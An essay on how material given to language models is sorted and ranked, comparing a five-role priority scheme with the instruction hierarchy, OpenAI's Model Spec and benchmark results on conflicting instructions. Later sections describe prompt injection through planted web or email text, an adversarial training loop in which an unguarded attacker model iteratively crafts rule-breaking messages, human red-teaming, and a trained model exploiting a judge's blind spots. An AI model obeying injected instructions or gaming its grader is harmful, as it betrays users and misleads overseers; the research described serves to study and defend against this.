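# Context Packages for Language Models: How Authority, Exemplars, Constraints, Rubrics and Metadata Interact under a Priority Ordering

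## What a context package contains

A context package is everything that someone gives a language model with a request, sorted into parts that serve different purposes. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, takes in text and produces more text, and its output depends heavily on its input. *Context Engineering* (Calboreanu, 2026) illustrates this with a project status report. The model produces a generic template full of placeholders if it is only told to write one. The first draft is much better if the request comes with the project plan, last month's report, the required format and a note that the reader is a government program manager.

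Elias Calboreanu sorts the material in a context package into five roles: Authority, Exemplar, Constraint, Rubric and Metadata. He ranks them in that order, so that the higher one takes precedence when two conflict. Calboreanu works at a lab of The Swift Group, a company in Maryland, and he supports the scheme with records of four months of his own professional work with AI tools. The scheme is advice to people who assemble packages, and most of the evidence on whether models follow its ranking comes from researchers who were not testing it.

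### What the model receives

A model processes text as tokens, small chunks that are often a word or part of a word. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process in a single request. According to OpenAI's prompting guide for developers, the GPT-4.1 models, which newer ones have since replaced, have a window of up to a million tokens, enough for several novels. Instructions, attached files and earlier turns of the conversation all count toward the limit.

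Programs that use a model usually send this material as a list of messages, each with a label called a message role. In OpenAI's version, a developer message contains the application's rules, a user message contains what the user typed, and an assistant message contains the model's earlier output. Many systems also have a system message for standing rules and a tool message for results from a search or another program. OpenAI compares the developer message to a function in a programming language and the user message to its arguments, which are the values the function runs on.

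The roles in a context package describe what each piece of text is for, whereas a message role marks where the text came from. A single user message may contain text with several package roles, such as a contract, a sample letter and a deadline.

A message may also contain in-context examples, which show the desired output. OpenAI's illustration is a developer message with instructions to give product reviews one-word labels, followed by three labeled reviews. Praise for a pair of headphones is labeled positive, a complaint about customer service is labeled negative, and a review describing the battery as acceptable but the ear pads as cheap is labeled neutral. The model picks up the pattern and applies it to the next review without retraining, which is usually called few-shot learning.

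The whole context package reaches the model as one sequence. Software joins the messages end to end and inserts markers to show where each begins and whose it is. In an older format for Claude, developers had to write labels for the human and the assistant into the prompt to show who was speaking, according to W3Schools' tutorial *AWS Amazon Anthropic Claude*. The order of the pieces is an engineering choice and can change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* explains that, beginning with GPT-6.2, the company's interface places a developer's top-level instructions after the rest of the input.

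A governing document and a passing remark arrive in the same stream, and the model can tell them apart only by wording, position, labels and its own training. Developers train models to respect message roles, but not necessarily labels that a user makes up. In an older version of its advice on marking up prompts, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said it had not trained the model on any canonical set of tags and recommended names that made sense for the content. Calboreanu likewise concedes that current tools do not enforce his five roles, so a file headed "Authority" has only whatever force that heading has as text.

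Choosing and arranging this material has been called "context engineering" since June 2025, when Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy both publicly preferred the term to "prompt engineering". Willison (2025), a programmer who quoted both of them on his blog that month, thought the new term would stick. He complained that most people had taken "prompt engineering" to be a pretentious name for typing things into a chatbot.

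### The five roles

Calboreanu gives the example of a company that uses a model to write a proposal for a customer. The model receives four things: the customer's requirements document, which mandates a 15-page response with 8 specific subsections; the company's capability statement, which describes what the company can do; a failed response by an earlier team; and the typed prompt, which includes an instruction to be concise and keep to 5 pages. The table lists these beside his definitions.

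| Role and rank | What it does | Calboreanu's examples | In the proposal package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (1) | Gives permission, sets boundaries, "defines success criteria" | Requirements document, design constraint, approval signature | Customer's requirements: 15 pages, 8 subsections |
| Exemplar (2) | Shows a pattern for the form of the output | Previous report, template, earlier work that succeeded | Capability statement |
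| Constraint (3) | States limits, prohibitions and technical requirements | Word limit, format specification, version of a programming interface | The earlier team's failed response |
| Rubric (4) | Gives the criteria and quality standards for judging the output | Definition of done, assessment checklist, quality gate | Nothing |
| Metadata (5) | Describes the request and the person making it | Project name, stakeholder's name, deadline | Typed prompt: be concise, 5 pages |

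On this ranking the 15 pages win. The entries themselves need some comment, because several are less obvious than the table makes them look.

Authority can come from a document's place in the workflow, not only from a customer or a superior. Calboreanu runs larger jobs through four stages: a Reviewer stage establishes what the task requires, a Design stage produces a plan, a Builder stage carries it out, and an Auditor stage compares the result with the plan. The plan is the Authority for the Builder and Auditor stages. When he wrote his own paper this way, the Design stage took a single conversation of about fifteen minutes, and a model helped write the resulting document, which governed everything afterwards.

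Metadata includes facts about a request, such as a project name or a deadline, and also the typed prompt. Including the prompt seems odd, since it is the request itself, but Calboreanu does so deliberately. Calboreanu uses the term "Metadata Paradox" for the result, in which the prompt starts the work but has the least influence on the output.

Two of the proposal documents could also fit other categories. The capability statement is a kind of Exemplar because it shows the model how the company presents itself, but a proposal writer would surely want it mainly for the facts. The failed response is an example in form, and it counts as a Constraint only because it shows what to avoid. Someone has to tell the model that the response failed, since the text may not show it. The package has no Rubric. If the customer has said how it will score the bids, that information is presumably in the requirements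 document.

### Where the roles overlap

That last point is a general difficulty with the scheme. By Calboreanu's definition, an Authority "defines success criteria", and a Rubric holds evaluation criteria. It is hard to see how the two differ except in rank (1 for an Authority, 4 for a Rubric).

Limits are also hard to assign to one role. His first example of a Constraint is a word limit, yet his examples of Authority include a "design constraint". In the package he assembled for his own paper, he lists a 12-page limit under Authority, but puts a cap of 11 tables under Constraint, along with a remark that there is no strict word limit. Page layout appears under four of the five roles. The same package includes a double-column template as Authority and an earlier paper as an Exemplar for layout. A format specification is one of his standard examples of a Constraint, and in one of his illustrations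 of a conflict, the Rubric sets a single-column layout.

He also recommends what he calls an Operator Authority, a file of the user's standing preferences that goes into every package. Its entries include a ban on the word "delve" and a rule that each file must have a version number and a date. He describes the file as a set of constraints and ranks it as an Authority.

The five roles also include no obvious place for the material the output is about. Calboreanu counts raw data as a Constraint in one passage, but in the package for his paper, the evidence is in a separate group of "operational elements" outside the five roles.

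Fuzzy borders between roles probably matter little for sorting alone. Calboreanu argues that assigning roles makes people ask what each file contributes, and that they often find some files add only noise. Fuzzy borders wouldn't remove that benefit. But the scheme also ranks files by role, so the borders affect which file takes priority. Suppose the proposal package included a successful ten-page bid as an Exemplar. Filed as Authority, the customer's 15-page rule would outrank the bid. If someone copied the rule word for word into a separate list of limits and filed that list under Constraint, the bid would outrank the rule.

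I think the trouble comes from assigning roles to whole files rather than to individual sentences. One requirements document can authorise the work, limit its length and state how the customer will mark it.

### Other ways of dividing a prompt

The companies that make the models also advise users to separate the parts of a prompt, though they divide it differently and for a different purpose. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends putting instructions, context, examples and variable input each in its own pair of tags, so that the model does not mistake one for another. Each document in a set gets a tag for its content and another for its source. The source tag is close to Metadata in the ordinary sense, and does not include the user's request. None of these tags sets an order of precedence. Anthropic also advises placing long documents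 near the top, above the instructions and the question, which it says improves performance.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) divides the material for Claude Code, the company's coding tool, by where it is stored and when the model needs it. The categories are the system prompt, a short file of notes about the project, "skills" that the model consults when a task calls for them, and references such as specifications, mockups and rubrics. A specification may be a detailed suite of tests, in which case a single file is used both to direct the work and to judge it, so Calboreanu's Authority and Rubric would coincide.

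OpenAI's general guide divides a developer message into four sections: Identity, Instructions, Examples and Context. They usually appear in that order, with Context near the end because it tends to change between requests, but again the order is not a ranking. A longer template in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for an older model, has separate headings for success criteria and constraints. This roughly matches Calboreanu's distinction between Rubric and Constraint, although the model must meet OpenAI's success criteria before it gives its final answer, so they apply to doing the task as much as to evaluating it. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI offers sample prompts for particular behaviours instead of a template.

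OpenAI ranks messages by sender, so the developer's text takes priority over the user's, whatever the text is for. This doesn't help much with the proposal. If an employee pastes the customer's requirements into a chat and adds a request for five pages, both arrive in a message with the same label, so the ranking doesn't establish which takes priority. When OpenAI wants one consideration to yield to another within a message, it states the priority for that specific case. For example, a sample instruction in the GPT-5.5 guide asks the model to use few rounds of tool calls, but not to let that aim "outrank correctness".

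*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offers a more elaborate division. It starts with the constraints on a task, then identifies the information the model needs to satisfy them, which it calls context assets. The constraints may be technical, such as a finite context window; regulatory, such as privacy law; institutional, arising from how an organisation runs its work; or normative, arising from professional judgement. In a project on marking practice answers for a school examination, the assets included syllabus statements, official definitions of verbs such as "analyse" and "explain", descriptions of each performance band, and the maximum mark for the question.

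In Calboreanu's terms, the syllabus would be an Authority, the band descriptions a Rubric and the maximum mark a Constraint. Xu and colleagues define a constraint more broadly, as anything in the environment that "guides, restricts, or evaluates" what the system does, which covers most of what Calboreanu divides among three roles. They expect one asset to serve several constraints and one constraint to need several assets. The marking system, for example, used some of its assets first to write the criteria for a question and then to check those criteria.

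Xu and colleagues do not rank the assets either. The closest they come is distinguishing hard constraints, which the system must satisfy, from soft ones, which leave room for discretion. One of their examples of a soft constraint is a preference voiced during an interaction, which would cover the request for five pages. The customer's 15 pages are plausibly a hard constraint, so the proposal would be the same length as under Calboreanu's ranking. But if the company also had a firm rule against proposals longer than ten pages, the package would contain two hard constraints on length, and Xu and colleagues give no rule for choosing between them.

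## How a fixed ranking settles a conflict

Under Calboreanu's ranking, when two firm demands conflict, the higher-ranked one wins. In one of his examples, a prompt calls for a casual tone but is overridden by an Authority that specifies the format of the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes journals. In another, a plan with eight sections overrides a sample with three. Each example has only two instructions, but a real package may hold dozens, and the rule must be stated more exactly to cover those.

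### The rule step by step

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, supply one. They wrote it for a test in which a numbered tag gives each instruction its rank, but the logic would be the same for ranks that come from Calboreanu's roles:

1. Divide the text into instructions, the smallest pieces that influence what the model does. "Translate to English; keep it concise" contains two.
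2. Give each instruction a rank.
3. Find the conflict groups, which are sets of instructions that exclude one another.
4. In each group, let the best-ranked instruction win and suppress the rest. An instruction outside every group stays in force.
5. Accept the output only if it satisfies every instruction still in force.

Only the order of the ranks counts. Ranks of 1, 2 and 50 give the same result as 1, 2 and 3.

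In the proposal, the prompt contains instructions to be concise and to keep to 5 pages. The 5 pages and the customer's 15 form a conflict group, and the 15 pages take priority. The instruction to be concise still applies, along with the customer's 8 subsections, because a writer can fill 15 pages without padding. The result should be 15 concise pages. Ranking whole files makes this easy to miss because it suggests that everything in the prompt is overridden.

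The outcome also depends on what the customer means by 15 pages. If the figure is a maximum, a 5-page proposal satisfies both instructions, so they don't conflict. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat line limits of 79 and 120 characters as compatible, because code that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one. In one of Calboreanu's own cases, a plan with eight sections overrides a prompt to "make it shorter", but eight short sections would satisfy both.

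Conflicts can also run in chains. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, define the active instructions with a formula, in which I is the set of all instructions in the input:

active = I \ { i ∈ I : some j ∈ I outranks i and conflicts with i }

Under the formula, an instruction is active unless a higher-ranked one conflicts with it. Suppose the Authority forbids tables, the Exemplar puts the prices in a table, and the prompt asks for the prices in a paragraph. The Authority overrides the Exemplar's table. But read literally, the formula still lets that table override the prompt's paragraph, even though the table has already been overridden, so no active instruction determines where the prices go.

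Working through the instructions from highest rank to lowest avoids this. Each one is kept only if the output can satisfy it along with all those already kept. The ban on tables therefore stays, the request for a table is dropped, and the request for a paragraph stays. The idea resembles one in *Preferred Subtheories* (Brewka, 1989), which proposes reasoning from contradictory premises by building consistent arguments from the most reliable of them. *Twenty-Five Years of Preferred Subtheories* traces later versions of this approach in fields as different as voting and reasoning about time.

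### Ranks and weights

People who agree on a ranking can still disagree about how to apply it. Suppose the customer requires at least 15 pages (Authority), but three lower-ranked instructions favour at most 5: the sample bid is that long (Exemplar), the marking criteria reward that length (Rubric), and the prompt specifies it (Metadata). The table compares three drafts. In the weighted score, an Authority instruction is worth 5 points, an Exemplar 4, and so on down to 1 for Metadata.

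| Draft | Authority: at least 15 pages | Lower ranks: at most 5 pages | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 10 pages short | Met | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 |
| 15 pages | Met | 10 pages over | 5 |
| 20 pages | Met | 15 pages over | 5 |

If the ranking means override within a conflict group, the 15-page and 20-page drafts are equally good, because the wish for 5 pages no longer counts. Lexicographic choice satisfies the top rank as fully as possible, then uses the next rank to decide among the remaining drafts. It picks 15 pages because that is closer to the sample's length. A weighted sum picks 5 pages, because the combined weight of three modest wishes exceeds the weight of the customer's.

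Calboreanu writes of one priority "overriding" another, which fits the first reading, and a weighted sum would defeat his purpose. Override and lexicographic choice agree in most ordinary cases, but they differ when nobody can fully satisfy the top instruction. If the company has only enough material for 12 pages, a 12-page draft and a 3-page draft both fail under override, which offers no way to choose between them. Under lexicographic choice, the 12-page draft ranks higher.

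A weighted sum can imitate a strict ranking if each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. With weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the three lower-ranked instructions in the example total 11, so the customer's instruction prevails with 16. Two more 5-page samples would bring the Exemplars alone to 24, so the weights would have to change whenever someone added a file.

### Ties, vague wishes and joint conflicts

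Calboreanu gives no rule for conflicts between two instructions of equal rank, although his method makes such ties likely. The customer's requirements, the plan from the Design stage and the user's file of standing preferences are all Authorities. If the plan sets a length of 12 pages and the customer asks for 15, both instructions have rank 1.

Zhang and colleagues break ties in favour of the instruction that comes later in the prompt. Legal reasoning has three older principles, which prefer the later rule, the rule from the higher authority, or the more specific rule. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) describes a program that can work with any of them. Suppose the customer's software department set 20 pages for software bids in April, its head office set 15 for all bids in May, and a regional office sent a note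 in June asking for 12. Preferring the latest rule gives 12 pages, preferring the highest authority gives 15, and preferring the most specific rule gives 20.

Position in the prompt is a poor substitute for any of these unless someone has arranged the files with care, because the last file in a package uploaded by hand may be last by accident. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes a deliberate arrangement for Codex, the company's coding tool. Codex joins a project's instruction files in order, from the top folder down to the folder where the user is working, and later files override earlier ones because they are closer to the task.

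Another option is to keep the strict order between ranks but weigh items of equal rank against each other. The *Guide to Constraint Programming* describes systems like this, where a weighted sum can resolve conflicts between constraints of the same strength but the weakest constraints have no influence on the result.

Vague instructions cause a different problem. If an Authority calls for thorough coverage and the prompt calls for brevity, the two don't become incompatible at any particular length, so they form no conflict group. Lexicographic choice works badly here because the writer would have to cover the subject as thoroughly as possible before considering brevity, and there is always more to cover. A weighted sum would find a compromise, but someone would have to choose the weights. It is usually easier to turn the higher-ranked instruction into a yes-or-no test, such as whether the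 text covers a list of topics, and then write as briefly as that test allows.

Some instructions conflict only as a group. For example, one instruction might set a limit of 500 words, another might require eight sections, and a third might require at least 100 words per section. Any two can be satisfied together: eight sections of about 60 words fit within the limit, five sections of 100 words meet it exactly, and eight sections of 100 words are possible without a limit. All three together require at least 800 words. Checking for conflicting pairs finds none, so every instruction stays in force and no output can satisfy them all. Kariyappa and Suh's formula has the same gap because it defines conflict between two instructions at a time.

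The top-down procedure resolves the conflict between eight sections, a 500-word limit and a 100-word minimum per section by dropping the lowest-ranked instruction. If the eight sections come from an Authority, the limit from a Constraint and the minimum from a Rubric, it drops the minimum. If the minimum comes from an Exemplar instead, it drops the limit. Thirty instructions make 435 pairs and more than a billion possible subsets, but working down from the top takes only thirty checks. For each check, someone must still notice any conflict, such as eight sections of 100 words exceeding the 500-word limit.

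Zhang and colleagues mostly kept these difficulties out of their test. When they added conflicts to the prompts of real AI agents, they used a model to exclude constraints too vague to have a clear opposite, then to check for clashes between groups and for sets of instructions that were nearly impossible to follow. Even so, one of their published samples depends on whether a class name counts as code, which a ranking cannot determine. The winning instruction forbids the agent to display any user code, and the user asks for the names of the classes in that code.

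Conditional instructions make joint conflicts harder still. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, discuss a well-known puzzle about a corporal with three superior officers. The Captain orders him to turn the heating on in winter. The Major, who outranks the Captain, orders him to keep the window closed in winter. The Colonel, who outranks both, orders him to open the window whenever the heating is on. He can obey any two of them but not all three, and three established procedures give him different advice:

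- **Greedy** applies the highest-ranking order whose condition already holds. The heating is off at first, so the Colonel's order does not yet apply. The corporal closes the window for the Major and turns on the heating for the Captain, and by then it is too late to obey the Colonel.
- **Reduction** starts from a guess at the final state, here heating on and window open. It treats every order whose condition holds in that state as unconditional, then applies them by rank. The Colonel's order opens the window, the Major's fails, and the Captain's turns on the heating, which confirms the guess.
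- **Optimization** first selects the orders to obey, by rank. The Colonel's and the Major's are compatible as long as the heating stays off, so the Captain's order drops out and the window stays closed.

All three procedures use the same ranking, but each violates a different officer's order. Optimization matches the top-down procedure described above. A person who drafts a proposal from the first page to the last could easily follow the greedy procedure by accident if they include a price table early and only later reach a rule about proposals that contain one.

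### Samples above limits

Calboreanu ranks Exemplar above Constraint, so a 900-word sample would override a 500-word limit. He gives no reason for this order, and none of his worked cases includes a conflict between the two roles.

One could argue that samples should overrule limits because a sample that a customer has accepted is known to work, whereas a limit may be left over from an old template. A sample also conveys many details that nobody would think to write down as rules. Calboreanu reports 34% fewer requests for clarification when the package included an Exemplar, but that supports including samples, not letting them overrule limits. He also reports that 68% of the outputs that needed revision violated an unstated constraint. If anything, this suggests that limits matter a good deal to whether he accepts the work.

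The ranking looks worse with other kinds of Constraint. If the sample code uses version 1 of a programming interface and the Constraint requires version 2, the ranking selects version 1. Likewise, a sample report that names a client would override a rule against naming clients.

A defender could reply that an Exemplar governs the pattern of the output, and that a sample's length is only a fact about the sample. Kariyappa and Suh make a related point that the same message can be an instruction in one context and plain data in another. In their example, an email asks when a company will release its next model. The email is material to report if the user has asked for a summary of the inbox, but a request to act on if the user has asked the model to answer new emails. By the same reasoning, a 900-word sample might carry no instruction about length, and the 500-word limit would stand. But then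 someone has to decide which features of the sample are binding, and that decision settles the conflict more than the ranking does.

The stronger objection is that a limit usually governs one feature of the output, while a sample governs many. If the limit ranks higher, the sample still governs everything else. If the sample ranks higher, the limit is followed only if the sample already complies with it or leaves the matter open. Ranking limits above samples would therefore lose little, and a user who knows that a limit is out of date can delete it.

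### The typed prompt in last place

Calboreanu calls the prompt's low rank "counterintuitive but essential". His main reason for this Metadata Paradox is that the work is divided into stages. By the time someone types "build this paper", the earlier stages have settled what the paper should be, and the Builder's job is "execution, not invention". He also argues that a model without a ranking will often follow the most recent instruction, which is the prompt, instead of the most authoritative one. In the proposal, the ranking protects the company from an employee who wants a short document and has forgotten what the customer requires.

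One objection to ranking the governing document above the prompt is that the prompt is often the newest and most specific evidence of what the user wants. The objection is strongest when the same person wrote both. For example, a user whose standing preferences ban the word "delve" may later ask for a short article about the word's history, and under the ranking the ban would still apply.

Many coding projects do the opposite. They keep instructions for AI agents in files named AGENTS.md, and Augment Code, a company that sells coding tools, quotes the specification's rule for conflicts: "explicit user chat prompts override everything". The two rules prevent different mistakes. An AGENTS.md file usually holds a team's own conventions, which the user can often waive. An employee can't waive a customer's page requirement, and under the AGENTS.md rule the company would submit 5 pages and might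 lose the bid. Neither rule depends on whether the user has the authority to change the document, though that is what matters in both settings.

Calboreanu's own records do not follow the ranking strictly. He classed 78 of his 200 interactions as having "verbal" Authority, meaning that he had stated the Authority in the prompt. Under the five roles, that text would be Metadata. A user can apparently create an Authority by typing it, but the scheme has no test for telling such a statement from a passing wish.

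A user who accepts the ranking and later changes their mind must change the governing document. Calboreanu requires this for plans. If the Builder stage shows that the plan is incomplete, the work goes back to the Design stage. The file of standing preferences has a version number, so the user can edit it and save a new version. The employee with the proposal would have to ask the customer for an amendment, then replace the old requirements in the package, because leaving both versions in would create a tie between two Authorities.

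The procedure becomes slightly circular if the model edits the plan. "Cut the plan to six sections" is a typed prompt, and it conflicts with a plan that has eight. Making the amendment a separate task solves this, because the plan is then only the text being edited and has no authority over the prompt. Calboreanu's Design stage already works much like this, since his own plan came out of a short conversation with a model. The lowest-ranked text in one stage can thus produce the highest-ranked document in the next. This is a lot of work for a small job, and he exempts emails and short documents from the full set of stages. When a package has no governing document, much less in it can override the prompt.

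### The package for Calboreanu's paper

The package that Calboreanu assembled for his own paper may contain a conflict between an older decision and a newer one. The Authority entry sets a 12-page limit, while the Constraint entry describes a working paper with no strict word limit. His ranking puts Authority above Constraint, so the paper should be no longer than 12 pages. The limit also applies if the entries are compatible, since a paper without a word limit can still have a page limit.

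The published paper has the 47 references listed in the Authority entry and stays within the cap on tables, but it is far longer than 12 pages. Page 22 is partway through a table of findings, and five whole sections, two appendices and the reference list come after it.

According to Calboreanu's account of the revisions, the paper was first planned for an IEEE conference, then restructured as a working paper in version 2.0. The 12-page limit looks like a remnant of the conference plan. The Constraint entry reflects the later decision, as does the Metadata entry, which calls the revision a preprint. By his own rules, Calboreanu should have updated the Authority when the plan changed. A model that followed the ranking strictly would have cut the paper to 12 pages, which he evidently no longer wanted.

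## Authority carried by message roles

Companies train models to rank messages by sender, in an order researchers call the instruction hierarchy. System messages override developer messages, which override user messages, which override tool outputs. Every document in a context package has to arrive in one of these messages, and the message's rank may give the document more or less authority than its role in the package calls for.

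### The levels in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and assigns each instruction a level of authority.

| Level | Source of the instructions | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | The Model Spec, and messages that OpenAI adds | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages |
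| Developer | Messages from whoever built the application, and some defaults | Higher levels |
| User | Messages from the person using it, and some defaults | Higher levels |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Developers and users, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool results, attachments, quoted text, images, the model's own earlier messages | Not applicable, because the model should treat them as information |

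This version dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and none of the changes they list affects the levels.

Many of OpenAI's own rules have less authority than a user's request. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them. The model should generally comply, because the request outranks the policy against abuse. If a user asks for help with a bomb, however, the model must follow a rule that no message can override.

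The model finds the instructions in force by a procedure similar to the top-down one described earlier. It collects every instruction in the Model Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages, and assigns each a level based on where it appears. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with an applicable higher-level one, is replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. The word "applicable" avoids the problem with chains in Kariyappa and Suh's formula, because an instruction that has already been overridden can't override another.

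OpenAI also treats a request as conflicting with an instruction if it goes against the instruction's implied intent. In one example, a developer sets the model up as an assistant for a recipe app, and a user asks for the latest sports news. Their explicit demands don't conflict, since the developer never mentioned sports, but the model should still decline and offer help with cooking.

### Instructions inside documents

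Under the Model Spec, an instruction in an attachment, a tool result or a quoted passage has no authority of its own. This rule guards against prompt injection, an attack in which a stranger plants text in a web page or an email to redirect the model.

Unquoted text can delegate part of its authority to a document. In an example from OpenAI, a developer passes along a customer's communication preferences and tells the model to use them for style only. The preferences ask for a thank-you line at the end of each reply and for any shipping discount the customer wants. The model should add the line but refuse the discount, because the developer gave the preferences authority only over style.

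A user can also delegate authority without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's AGENTS.md file, even though the assistant reads that file through a tool. OpenAI added this clarification in October 2025. The model has to judge how far this implied authority extends. An AGENTS.md file in the working folder deserves more trust than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. If the user might have intended an instruction but following it could do serious damage, the model should ask first.

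The Model Spec's list of quotation formats includes XML, JSON and YAML as well as quotation marks, so it seems to cover the tags that Anthropic recommends. Read literally, the Model Spec gives a requirements document inside such tags no authority unless a sentence outside them grants it some, whatever the tag is called. Models may not apply this rule strictly, since OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

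### Training a model to keep the order

The ranking of message roles goes back to a 2024 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues, which placed system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user. For example, if a system message forbids revealing a PIN and a user asks for it, the model should refuse. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Wallace's group fine-tuned models on artificial conflicts of this kind, and OpenAI has not published the dataset.

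OpenAI did publish a later training set, which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe along with the rule they train. Let B₀ be every possible response, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the i-th role allows, counting down from the system message. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response belongs to both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Each role's instructions narrow the set of acceptable responses, unless they would leave none. Taken literally, this formula drops all of a role's instructions if one of them can't be met. If a developer required 15 pages and a user asked for 5 concise pages, the model would ignore the request for concision as well as the page count. The accompanying explanation by Guo and colleagues is more sensible, because it has the model ignore only the lower-priority instructions that conflict with higher-priority ones.

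Training a model to follow this priority ordering is difficult. A model that breaks a system rule after a user argues against it may have ranked the user's message above the system message, or it may have been unable to do the task. Grading the response can be subjective, and a judge model can have blind spots that the trained model learns to exploit. The trained model may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing every request that mentions a password.

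Guo and colleagues therefore chose tasks that are easy apart from the conflict. One rule requires the word "kiwi" in the response; another requires valid JSON, a common data format. Each task consists of a high-priority rule, a short Python program that checks it, and an empty slot for a lower-priority message. Training then goes as follows:

1. An attacking model, which has no safety guardrails, writes a message for the slot that tries to make the other model break the rule.
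2. It tests the message on the model in training, sees whether the attack worked, and revises it until it stops or runs out of attempts.
3. The model in training answers the final version several times.
4. The Python program grades each answer, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The program checks only the high-priority rule, so its result remains valid whatever the attacker writes. The rule should also be simple, because if it involved counting, the attacker could win by making the model count thousands of words, and the model would learn about counting instead of priorities.

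Some tasks only look forbidden, so that a model can't do well simply by refusing. In one, the high-priority message contains a password marked as not confidential, and a refusal counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, resistance to conflicting instructions rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

The full training raised GPT-5-Mini's average from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 benchmarks, several of which contain tasks unlike those in the training set. The score on conflicts between developer and user rose from 83% to 95%, while the score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 86%. The researchers also paid 127 people to try to break the rules, and their success rate fell from 36.2% of tasks to 11.7%. Performance in ordinary chats declined slightly. The model gave a better answer than OpenAI's older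 o1 model in 66% of chats, down from 71% before the training.

These gains show that a developer can teach a model the order, and that practice on trivial rules carries over to less trivial ones. Training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the order, though, since an attacking model that Guo and colleagues trained against the finished version gradually succeeded more often. The exercises also differ from a context package. They pit up to six short rules against a hostile message, whereas a package may pit a long requirements document against a well-meaning employee's request.

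### The tests of early 2025

*IHEval*, a test from early 2025, covered conflicts among system messages, user messages, earlier conversation turns and tool results. According to a summary by Zeng and colleagues, models performed much worse when instructions conflicted, and stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, studied only system and user messages. They combined 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as at least 300 words against fewer than 50. They put one constraint in the system message and the other in the user message with the task, then swapped them, which made 1,200 prompts. A program checked which constraint each response satisfied.

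The six models satisfied a single constraint 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When instructions conflicted, they obeyed only the system message in 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of responses, averaged over several prompt arrangements. They seldom mentioned the conflict. Llama-3.1-70B did so most often, in 20.3% of responses, and Qwen hardly ever did.

Some of the failures came from the models' default tendencies. When both constraints were in the user message with no stated priority, all six models tended to use lowercase and write at least ten sentences. They differed on word count, where Qwen tended strongly towards the short version and Llama-3.1-8B towards the long one. A conflict over document length may therefore be resolved differently depending on the model.

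Geng and colleagues then stated the priority in words. The table shows the share of responses that satisfied only the constraint with priority. In the last column, the prompt also labels the two constraints, so that "Constraint 1" refers to a particular sentence.

| Model | System message alone | Priority stated in the user message | Priority stated, constraints labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 19.1% | 53.7% |
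| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 21.5% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% | 37.4% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 45.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 40.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 46.9% | 75.1% |

The labels accounted for most of the effect, and they helped slightly more when the guidance was in the user message than when it was in the system message. The labels' effect may explain why *IHEval* found so little benefit from stating the hierarchy, since a general principle leaves the model to work out which sentences it applies to. Geng and colleagues doubt that labels are practical in real applications, because someone has to know in advance which two sentences conflict. Someone assembling a context package may know which sentences conflict over the page count, but probably not which conflict over everything else.

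*Control Illusion* also compares the influence of social cues with that of message roles. In the social-cue prompts, both constraints are in the user message, but one has more prestige because it comes from a chief executive and the other from an intern, or because an expert or a majority supports it. The three models for which Zeng and colleagues give figures followed the more prestigious constraint in 31.2% to 60.8% of cases. When the two constraints were in separate messages, these models followed the system message in only 6.8% to 17.8% of cases.

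The figures are weaker evidence than they appear that models defer to a chief executive more than to a system message. If this test also swapped the constraints between the two sides, a model that ignored the titles would follow the constraint with the more prestigious title about half the time, and somewhat less often once responses that satisfied neither constraint were counted. Qwen's 31.2% to 47.0% is consistent with no deference, though Llama-3.1-70B's 56% to 61% on the longer prompts does suggest some. The low rate for the system message is more striking, because it is far below what indifference would produce. In these models, moving an instruction into the system message seems to have weakened it.

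### Results from 2026

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested that possibility directly. They gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible constraints and compared putting one constraint in the system message and the other in the user message with putting both in the user message. The difference isolates the effect of the system message, which raised obedience by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and by about 20 in two other models. It made almost no difference in two models and lowered obedience by 15 to 29 points in Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models. Three of the models with the worst results in *Control Illusion* thus belong to families in which putting an instruction in the system message can make the model less likely to follow it.

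The models in these comparisons are mostly small and available for anyone to download. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) includes larger commercial models, testing 32 model configurations five times each on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions. In some, a user asks for something that the system message forbids. In others, the user asks for an ordinary task, such as a summary of recent emails, and a tool returns text containing an instruction the user never gave.

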